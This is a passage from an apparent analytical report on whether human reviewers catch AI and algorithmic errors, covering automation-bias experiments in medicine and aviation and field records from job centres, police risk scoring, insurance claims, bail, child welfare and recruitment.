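Experiments can show whether real reviewers meet the error formula's condition, although they cannot refute the formula itself, which is arithmetic. Campagner and colleagues provide counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The rates below are calculated from the counts for four of these studies.

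| Study | AI wrong (e) | h | f | h/f | h/f needed | Errors: AI alone → after the doctors' decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 20% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 306 → 352 |
| Ulcerative colitis endoscopy | 20% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 869 → 683 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 252 → 282 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 27% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2,865 → 2,090 |

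In the first two rows, the AI was wrong about equally often, and the doctors corrected about two-thirds of its errors. But the doctors reading knee scans also overruled a fifth of its right answers, twice the share in the colitis study. That difference alone is why review increased errors in the knee study but reduced them in the colitis study. An employer that tested its recruiter only with planted errors would measure h, but not how often the recruiter overruled right answers.

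These doctors had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's answer, unlike a recruiter who starts from a recommendation. The AI was also simulated in all four studies in the table except the one on colorectal endoscopy. Across all seven studies, the doctors and the AI together did better than either alone in three, and in each of those the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and when the doctors departed from its answer, they were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which people facing a strong system fail to pick out the cases where it errs.

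### Joint performance across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

The error formula compares people working with the AI to the AI alone, so the result depends on whether the people or the AI were better to start with. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when people were better, it did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's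 help, which was still less than the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of those experiments predate generative AI, and the average loss was not stable even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

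Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The tasks also range well beyond yes-or-no decisions, so the average cannot be used to predict what a particular recruiter will achieve.

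*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a medical trial in which physicians scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4, a model that is now old, and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians evidently left most of its advantage unused. Because having access to an AI system differs from reviewing its every answer, the trial does not yield values for h and f.

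### The Swedish mammography trial

AI support gave better results in a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists without AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

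The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the two procedures. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. Doctors call this share "sensitivity", but in signal detection theory it is the hit rate, not d′. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The AI-supported procedure was therefore better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and did not find more cancers merely because radiologists recalled women more readily. Cancers that came to light between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but chance could explain that difference.

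The trial compared radiologists with and without AI. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists removed more of the AI's errors than they added. It strongly supports using AI to assist radiologists, but is much weaker evidence that human review makes an AI system safer.

Screening also shows why total errors can be a poor guide. Among 1,000 women in the AI group, about 8 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared later. Screening found 6.4 of these cancers, according to Sánchez, and at the reported specificity it also recalled about 15 healthy women. Together, the missed cancers and false recalls make between 16 and 17 errors. Clearing every woman without looking would have produced about 8 errors, all of them missed cancers.

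## Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias occurs when a reviewer relies too much on a system and makes a mistake they would have avoided alone. Reviewers can also miss a wrong output simply because the case is hard, so an experiment on automation bias should compare people's decisions with and without the system's advice. Some of the best-known experiments did not make this comparison, so their results look more dramatic than they are.

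### Errors of commission and errors of omission

A person makes an *error of commission* by following wrong advice, and an *error of omission* by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A recruiter who confirms a hiring tool's wrong rejection makes an error of commission. If the tool also flags CVs with suspicious dates, a recruiter who stops checking the dates on unflagged CVs, and so invites someone with an invented work history, makes an error of omission. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a standard definition of automation bias that covers both errors, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

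*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

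On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. In the NASA report, however, the unaided students did better only on the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students gave 88.7 correct responses and the unaided students gave 83.7.

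With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about a fifth of all events.

Errors of omission also occur in medicine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI wrongly suggested that some mammograms showed no cancer. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less often and for less time, so at least part of the problem arose before they judged the image.

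### Radiologists who saw wrong mammogram categories

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied errors of commission in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). As Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

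| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging mentions. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. For example, if they would have rated 65 per cent of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by about 45 points and right ones would have raised it by about 15.

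RSNA's *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a similar gap. Radiologists and other physicians were right in 85 to 93 per cent of cases when the AI's advice was right, and in 24 to 26 per cent when it was wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a study that did measure a baseline. In that study, a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by just over 11 percentage points, which is serious but much less than the gap of about 60 points in the RSNA report.

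### What "45.5 per cent of errors" means in the knee study

In a crossover study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with AI software and once without, at least two weeks apart. This study is separate from the knee study that Campagner and colleagues analysed. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent without the software to 96.4 per cent with it, and their average reading time fell from 14 seconds to 9.4.

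The researchers counted 132 readings in which a clinician had been right without AI but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. They attributed these errors to automation bias. How large this number seems depends on what it is compared with.

| The 132 readings as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All 8,000 readings with AI | 1.7% |
| Readings where the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone | About 24% |
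| All 290 errors that clinicians made with AI | 45.5% |

The 45.5 per cent figure is high partly because the software helped clinicians avoid many other errors. If it had helped less, the same 132 errors would have been a smaller share of the total. The identical figure for very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study is unrelated, because it is a rate of correct answers.

The study's percentages also give the two override rates. The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of readings. The clinicians gave the right answer in about 67 per cent of these (h) and rejected a correct AI diagnosis in fewer than 1 per cent of the others (f). Their review cut the error rate from about 9 per cent to less than 4 per cent. Without the AI, the clinicians had been right in about 77 per cent of the readings it got wrong, so its wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those readings by a net 10 percentage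 points. This is a clear example of automation bias, although the clinicians' review was still well worthwhile.

### Why people stop checking

One explanation is divided attention, where someone with several tasks leaves one of them to the system, as the students may have done with the gauges while they worked the joystick. But the aided students followed the target no better than the others, so the attention they saved did not visibly improve their main task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note from earlier research that people also show automation bias when they have only one task. The effort needed to check an output may then be the more important cause. A recruiter can check in seconds whether an applicant has a pilot's licence, but may need several minutes to judge whether experience in another industry is relevant.

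People also learn to trust a system that is usually right, even if they do not think it is infallible. The students in the flight experiment estimated that the aid was about 81 per cent reliable in announcing events, when the actual figure was 94 per cent, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. An employer could therefore convince its recruiter that the hiring tool makes mistakes without changing what the recruiter does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias, which fits the students' behaviour better than a belief that the aid was always right.

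Trust becomes harder to correct when errors are rare. If a recruiter spends a minute on each application, a tool that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases makes an error about every 20 minutes. At 0.5 per cent, it makes one about every three hours and 20 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. The same pattern occurs without AI. People who search images of luggage for weapons tend to miss a larger share when weapons are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

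Some of this effect is reasonable, since a recruiter should demand stronger evidence of an error when errors are rare. But a recruiter who stops opening applications has no evidence to judge. Reviewers can also miss errors because they are hard to detect. In the face recognition test by Edakoth and colleagues, false matches were common, so rarity cannot explain why reviewers missed the harder ones.

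The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts had limited time for half the images. They did better overall with AI, but bad advice changed about 7 per cent of assessments from right to wrong. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

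The time limit did not make such changes more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their estimates ended up further from the truth when the advice was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. A recruiter under pressure will not necessarily agree with the tool, but one who has no time to read has little basis for disagreeing. Time pressure can also weaken human review without AI. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents.

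Another proposed cause is diffused responsibility, in which each person relies on somebody else to check. In an experiment with crews of two, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teams made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. This matters for any rule that adds a second reviewer, because the benefit depends on whether the reviewers work independently. If two recruiters each miss 60 per cent of wrong rejections, the pair misses 36 per cent when they work independently and 60 per cent when the second simply follows the first.

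Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told professional pilots this in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who personally felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the feeling was not necessarily the cause.

### Physicians who received wrong advice from ChatGPT

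Randomised trials have now tested professionals using language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined whether errors in a model's advice impair the reasoning of physicians who have had AI training and can choose whether to consult the model. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the model. The group exposed to errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores.

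The researchers assigned the physicians at random, so a difference in skill between the groups is unlikely to explain the result. The result also shows that a 20-hour course did not eliminate automation bias. However, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the bias. It also had no group working without AI, so the difference it found, like the gap in the mammogram study, partly reflects the value of good advice.

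Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI considered six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong recommendations. The group that also saw cues about how reliable the recommendations were scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that physicians do not automatically give a newer model's advice the right amount of scrutiny.

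But the trial cannot show whether the newer model made automation bias stronger or weaker, because both groups saw wrong advice and neither used an older model. Since the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the model's own accuracy mattered little. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

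These trials also do not mean that language models make doctors worse overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that, in meta-analyses from that year, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The effect varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. A model can raise a doctor's average score and still lead the doctor to a mistake they would not have made alone.

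### When people reject good advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Psychologists measure how far people move towards advice with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. The AI says 60 per cent, and the pathologist settles on 46. The pathologist has moved 6 points towards an estimate that was 20 points away, so the weight given to the advice is 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

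If the advice is independent and about as good as the person's own estimate, it is sensible to move about halfway towards it, which is a weight of around 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average. They also cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI had an average weight of about 0.54. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, even 0.54 is too low. A high weight is therefore not by itself evidence of bias, because the right weight depends on how good the advice is.

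Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, may have found the same problem in a trial in which GPT-4 alone far outscored the physicians who could consult it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians spent an average of 519 seconds on each case with the model and 565 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians may have rejected good advice or never asked the questions that would have produced it. An employer would need to know which of these happened before attributing the result to algorithm aversion.

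*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common reason for disregarding a system. Suppose the hiring tool flags 1,000 CVs for suspicious dates and only 50 contain a real problem. After dismissing dozens of false alarms, a recruiter may start to dismiss every flag, including the 50 correct ones. The opposite happens when a long run of correct outputs leads a recruiter to stop checking.

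Research reviewed by Rosbach and colleagues also suggests that people follow a system when they trust it more than their own judgement, and are more likely to seek advice when they lack confidence. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same content as less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not the content was true. So a recruiter may distrust a clear explanation because it comes from the tool, then accept a score with no explanation on the next application because checking it would take too long.

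### Do experts resist wrong advice better?

In the mammogram, knee and tumour-cell experiments, more experienced people relied less on the system or resisted its errors better, but they were not immune. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the system's suggestion was wrong. The knee study also shows that experience changes how much a person can gain from AI.

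| Clinicians in the knee study | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Errors corrected per person | Times misled per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 |

The AI misled clinicians outside sports medicine almost three times as often as it misled the experts, but it also corrected about eight times as many of their errors. It was right in about 91 per cent of readings, which made it more accurate than these clinicians but less accurate than the experts. It therefore made sense for these clinicians to rely on it more than the experts did, and not all of their extra reliance should be called bias.

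Expertise most likely helps because an expert can reach an answer without the system and notice when the system's answer differs. General professional experience may not be enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists, as well as junior trainees, agree more often with wrong AI outputs. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who knew more about the task shifted their threshold as much as everyone else.

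Experience may protect recruiters from automation bias less than it protects radiologists. A surgeon can eventually see whether a ligament was torn, and a radiologist can learn from such results. A recruiter almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and so can review applications for 20 years without learning much about which rejections were wrong.

### From the laboratory to daily work

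Experiments are well suited to showing that wrong advice causes errors, because researchers know the right answer, can vary the advice and can give the same case to different people. Experiments are much less useful for predicting how many errors will go uncorrected in a particular workplace, partly because many of them use far more wrong advice than a working system would produce.

| Experiment | Where the errors came from | Share of advice or events affected |
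|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight | The researchers | 12% of events |
| Mammogram categories | The researchers | 30% of the last 40 suggestions |
| Knee MRI | The AI's own mistakes | About 9% of diagnoses |
| ChatGPT-5.1 trial | The researchers | 50% of cases |

Experiments in which the AI is often wrong exaggerate the total harm that automation bias would cause with a more accurate system. In the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy would be about 62 per cent if 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong, and about 77 per cent if 5 per cent were wrong and their behaviour did not change.

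But people may become suspicious and check more when advice is often wrong, so an experiment can underestimate how easily a rare error gets through in daily work. An employer therefore can't take h from an experiment with 30 per cent wrong advice, combine it with its own tool's 5 per cent error rate and expect a reliable forecast.

The experimental setting also differs from clinical practice. The clinicians in the knee study looked for one condition in 200 scans and had no patient in front of them. Real patients could make them more careful, while interruptions and a full day's work could make them less careful. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came somewhat closer to practice by giving physicians AI suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient, and it also found a sign of overreliance. Trust also takes longer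 to build at work than in an experiment, so ten correct mammogram suggestions are a poor substitute for two years of using a tool that seldom fails.

Asking reviewers whether an AI misled them will not establish whether it did. In interviews after the knee study, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, even though the researchers had warned them beforehand that its diagnoses were unreliable. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots sometimes "remembered" cues that had not been there. A recruiter could also sincerely report having checked an application that they had barely read.

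*Check the box!* is the closest experiment to the hiring case. It studied people who used an AI tool to preselect job applicants, and found that how intensively they verified the tool's output affected the quality of their decisions. This supports the idea that automation bias extends beyond aviation and medicine. An employer can observe this kind of verification by checking whether the recruiter opens the application and compares it with the job requirements before confirming a rejection.

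## Human review in courts, public services and firms

Organisations that use automated scores seldom learn which scores were wrong, so few can calculate how many errors their reviewers catch. Most can only count how often reviewers change an output. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls human oversight a centrepiece of global efforts to regulate government algorithms, but records of what overseers do are patchy. In some European and American records, clerks and police officers changed between 1 and 5 per cent of outputs, judges often departed from recommendations, and child-welfare staff were less likely to follow miscalculated scores.

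### Poland's job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The system used 24 pieces of information, some of which a clerk collected in an interview at the computer. The clerk had to choose one of 22 options to describe each person's main obstacle to finding work. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the system gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points. It put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as addiction or disability, and in practice the job centres offered them little.

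The clerks had the formal power to refuse the computer's result. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1% of cases. This figure is only a rough guide, because the article does not give the period or the number of decisions behind it. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

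In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. A job centre can find a profile useless without thinking it wrong, but these answers make it hard to interpret the clerks' 99 per cent acceptance rate as 99 per cent agreement.

The override rate may also understate how much the clerks influenced the results. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk could do this by choosing a different one of the 22 options, and the log would then record the result as accepted. In some offices the profile was just one part of a broader diagnosis, but many clerks left the decision to the computer.

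Unemployed people could not challenge the result or demand human intervention, so the clerk was the main safeguard at the job centre. The pressure to end the system came largely from outside the job centres. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

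### Spanish police and VioGén scores

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since July 2007 to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level, which determines how much police protection the woman receives. By January 2025 the police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

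Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe the algorithms in the earlier version of VioGén as classical statistical tools rather than AI. Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers left 95 per cent of scores unchanged, citing a 2014 publication. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation. If the rate had stayed constant, officers would have raised the level in roughly 356,000 assessments.

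Outsiders have not been able to check the figure. Eticas, which audits algorithms, offered the interior ministry a free internal audit, but the audit did not happen and Eticas had to work without access to the system. Its report also restates the figure as 95 per cent of *officers* choosing not to alter the score, which is a different claim. Every officer might change one score in 20, or a few experienced officers might make all the changes while the rest accept every score. The overall rate would be the same, but only the second case would mean that most women met an officer who never changed a score.

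Officers could not lower a score, so when they thought one was too high, the record counts their disagreement as acceptance. This rule prevents officers from taking protection away from a woman whom the system rates as high risk, but it also makes the 95 per cent acceptance rate a poor measure of how often they agreed with the scores.

Officers could, however, have raised low scores. The Star reports that about 8 per cent of women the system scored as being at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those at low risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, 55 victims had scores of negligible or low risk.

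Attentive officers would not necessarily have prevented the 55 deaths. Partners or former partners killed at least 247 women after an assessment between 2007 and 2024, or about 3 in every 10,000 women assessed. When killings are this rare, some will follow even a sensible assessment of low risk. To judge the officers, an investigator would need to know what each had learned about the case and whether it pointed to a higher risk.

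Some evidence raises concerns about the quality of review. Critics quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* say that few police officers have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it rely blindly on the algorithm's result. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question scores less when their workload increases. None of this evidence covers VioGén-2, the version police have used under a new protocol since 30 June 2025.

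### What a low override rate leaves open

A low override rate limits how many errors the reviewer can have corrected, but it may mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the tool is usually right. If every override was right, the correct-override rate h, which is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer corrects, equals the override rate divided by the tool's error rate e. If some were wrong, h is lower.

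| Override rate | Highest possible h if the tool is wrong in 1% of cases | In 5% of cases | In 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in Poland | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 5%, as in Spain | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The 1 per cent override rate in Poland does not show what share of the system's errors the clerks corrected, because nobody published an error rate. If the system put one person in five in the wrong profile, the clerks' formal overrides corrected at most 5 per cent of its errors, but if it was wrong about one person in 100, they may have corrected every error. The clerks' explanation that they lacked time is better evidence of rubber-stamping than the override rate.

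Sometimes the time spent per case is enough to show that human review was not meaningful. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on the US health insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. Where they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, though doctors had the authority to approve payment instead. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

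At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so ProPublica could show that the doctors had not examined the claims without knowing how often they overrode the software. Cigna replied that the process was a simple check of billing codes, mostly for inexpensive procedures that patients had already received. If so, many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's rules. Cigna could defend the software on that basis, but it would not have shown that the doctors' signatures added anything.

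An average of 20 seconds would be less conclusive, since a recruiter can judge some applications that quickly. An investigator would also need to know whether the recruiter had opened the CVs and what a second person would have decided without seeing the tool's scores.

### Kentucky judges and bail

Judges in Kentucky often overrode the recommendations that came with a risk score, so human reviewers do not inevitably accept nearly every recommendation. A 2011 state law required judges to consider a score for the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit another offence before trial. Release without money bail became the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but a judge could depart from it by giving a reason.

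Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that a law requiring judges to consider risk scores changed how they set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. The change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Whether or not the scores were accurate, the legal duty to consider them did not give them a lasting influence.

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined who benefited from the judges' discretion. The gap between Black and white defendants in initial bail decisions widened after the law took effect, partly because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more than judges elsewhere. Judges were also more likely to override the default for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant.

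Differences between counties can widen the gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 100 defendants, and judges in both release 40 per cent of them without money bail. County A has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and County B has the reverse. Judges in County A then follow the new default and raise their rate to 60 per cent for both groups, while the rate in County B stays at 40. Across both counties, the rate is now 56 per cent for white defendants and 44 per cent for Black defendants.

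Stevenson studied pretrial detention rather than the initial bail decision and found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for different regional trends, so the two studies are compatible. But the regional differences still matter to a Black defendant in County B, who benefits less from the reform. Albright's comparison of similar defendants is more troubling, because it suggests that judges applied the same score differently depending on race. It cannot prove discrimination in a particular case, since a judge may know relevant facts that the researcher does not.

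### Child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Call screeners there receive reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. A tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. They may disregard the score, but they need a supervisor's approval to disregard some of the highest scores.

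De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied decisions made while a technical fault caused the tool to display miscalculated scores. They recalculated the scores to identify which ones had been wrong when the screeners saw them. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

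This is stronger evidence than an override rate because it distinguishes between good and bad scores. It also comes from normal work, when the screeners did not know they would later be tested. But a score counted as "wrong" only if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, so the study does not show that the screeners would notice an error in the tool's design, which would also affect correctly calculated scores. The screeners also followed some of the miscalculated scores.

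The screeners probably did well because they had evidence of their own, having taken the call and being able to consult the county's records on the family. A recruiter who reads the whole application, rather than seeing only a score of 34, is in a somewhat similar position.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines four years of decisions at the same agency. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9. In interviews, the screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they thought the tool got wrong. The effect on accuracy was less clear, and a smaller gap does not by itself prove that the right families were investigated.

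Human discretion was associated with a wider racial gap in Kentucky and a narrower one in Allegheny County. An employer therefore cannot assume that a recruiter will correct a tool's bias or make it worse. To find out, the employer has to compare the tool's recommendations with the final decisions for each group.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports such a comparison at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 recommended candidates. The recruiters can skip this list, and between April 2023 and July 2025 they did so for 21,695 of 58,765 jobs. This rate of non-use is much higher than in the Polish job centres, although skipping a list is easier than formally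 refusing a result.

The study compares women's chances of selection with men's. A value of 100 means equal chances. A value of 70 means that if 10 per cent of the men in the database were selected, only 7 per cent of the women were.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance of selection (men = 100) |
|---|---|
| The AI, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates automatically | 70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 79 |
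| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched by themselves | 81 |
| Recruiters searching by themselves after checking the list | 88 |
| All selections by recruiters who checked the list | 85 |

Human review reduced the imbalance in the AI's list but left most of it in place. When recruiters added candidates from their own searches, the overall result was closer to parity. A recruiter in the hiring case who may only confirm or override rejections cannot add candidates this way.

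Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recruiters improved the AI's list. Recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so some of the difference between 81 and 85 may come from the kinds of jobs involved. The rise to 79 is harder to explain this way, because the AI's own list was almost equally unbalanced for the jobs where recruiters checked it (71) and for all jobs (70).

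The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. But Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they could only have guessed gender from other details in a CV. They may instead have weighed experience differently from the AI. The figures came closer to parity at each step, from viewing a candidate to opening the CV to making contact, which fits the idea that closer reading helps. Results also varied from month to month, perhaps because Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods.

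A value below 100 does not prove discrimination, because the comparison covers everyone with an available CV, whether or not they were qualified, and some occupations have few women. Kaya and Bogers therefore also compared men and women within each of 87 job categories. Men were still more likely to be contacted in 74 of them, including childcare, where most of the CVs were from women. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

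### The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment

Field records cannot easily show what a reviewer would have decided without the tool, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a controlled experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

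In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany took the role of applicants. To simulate job performance, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. To simulate repaying a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. A "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

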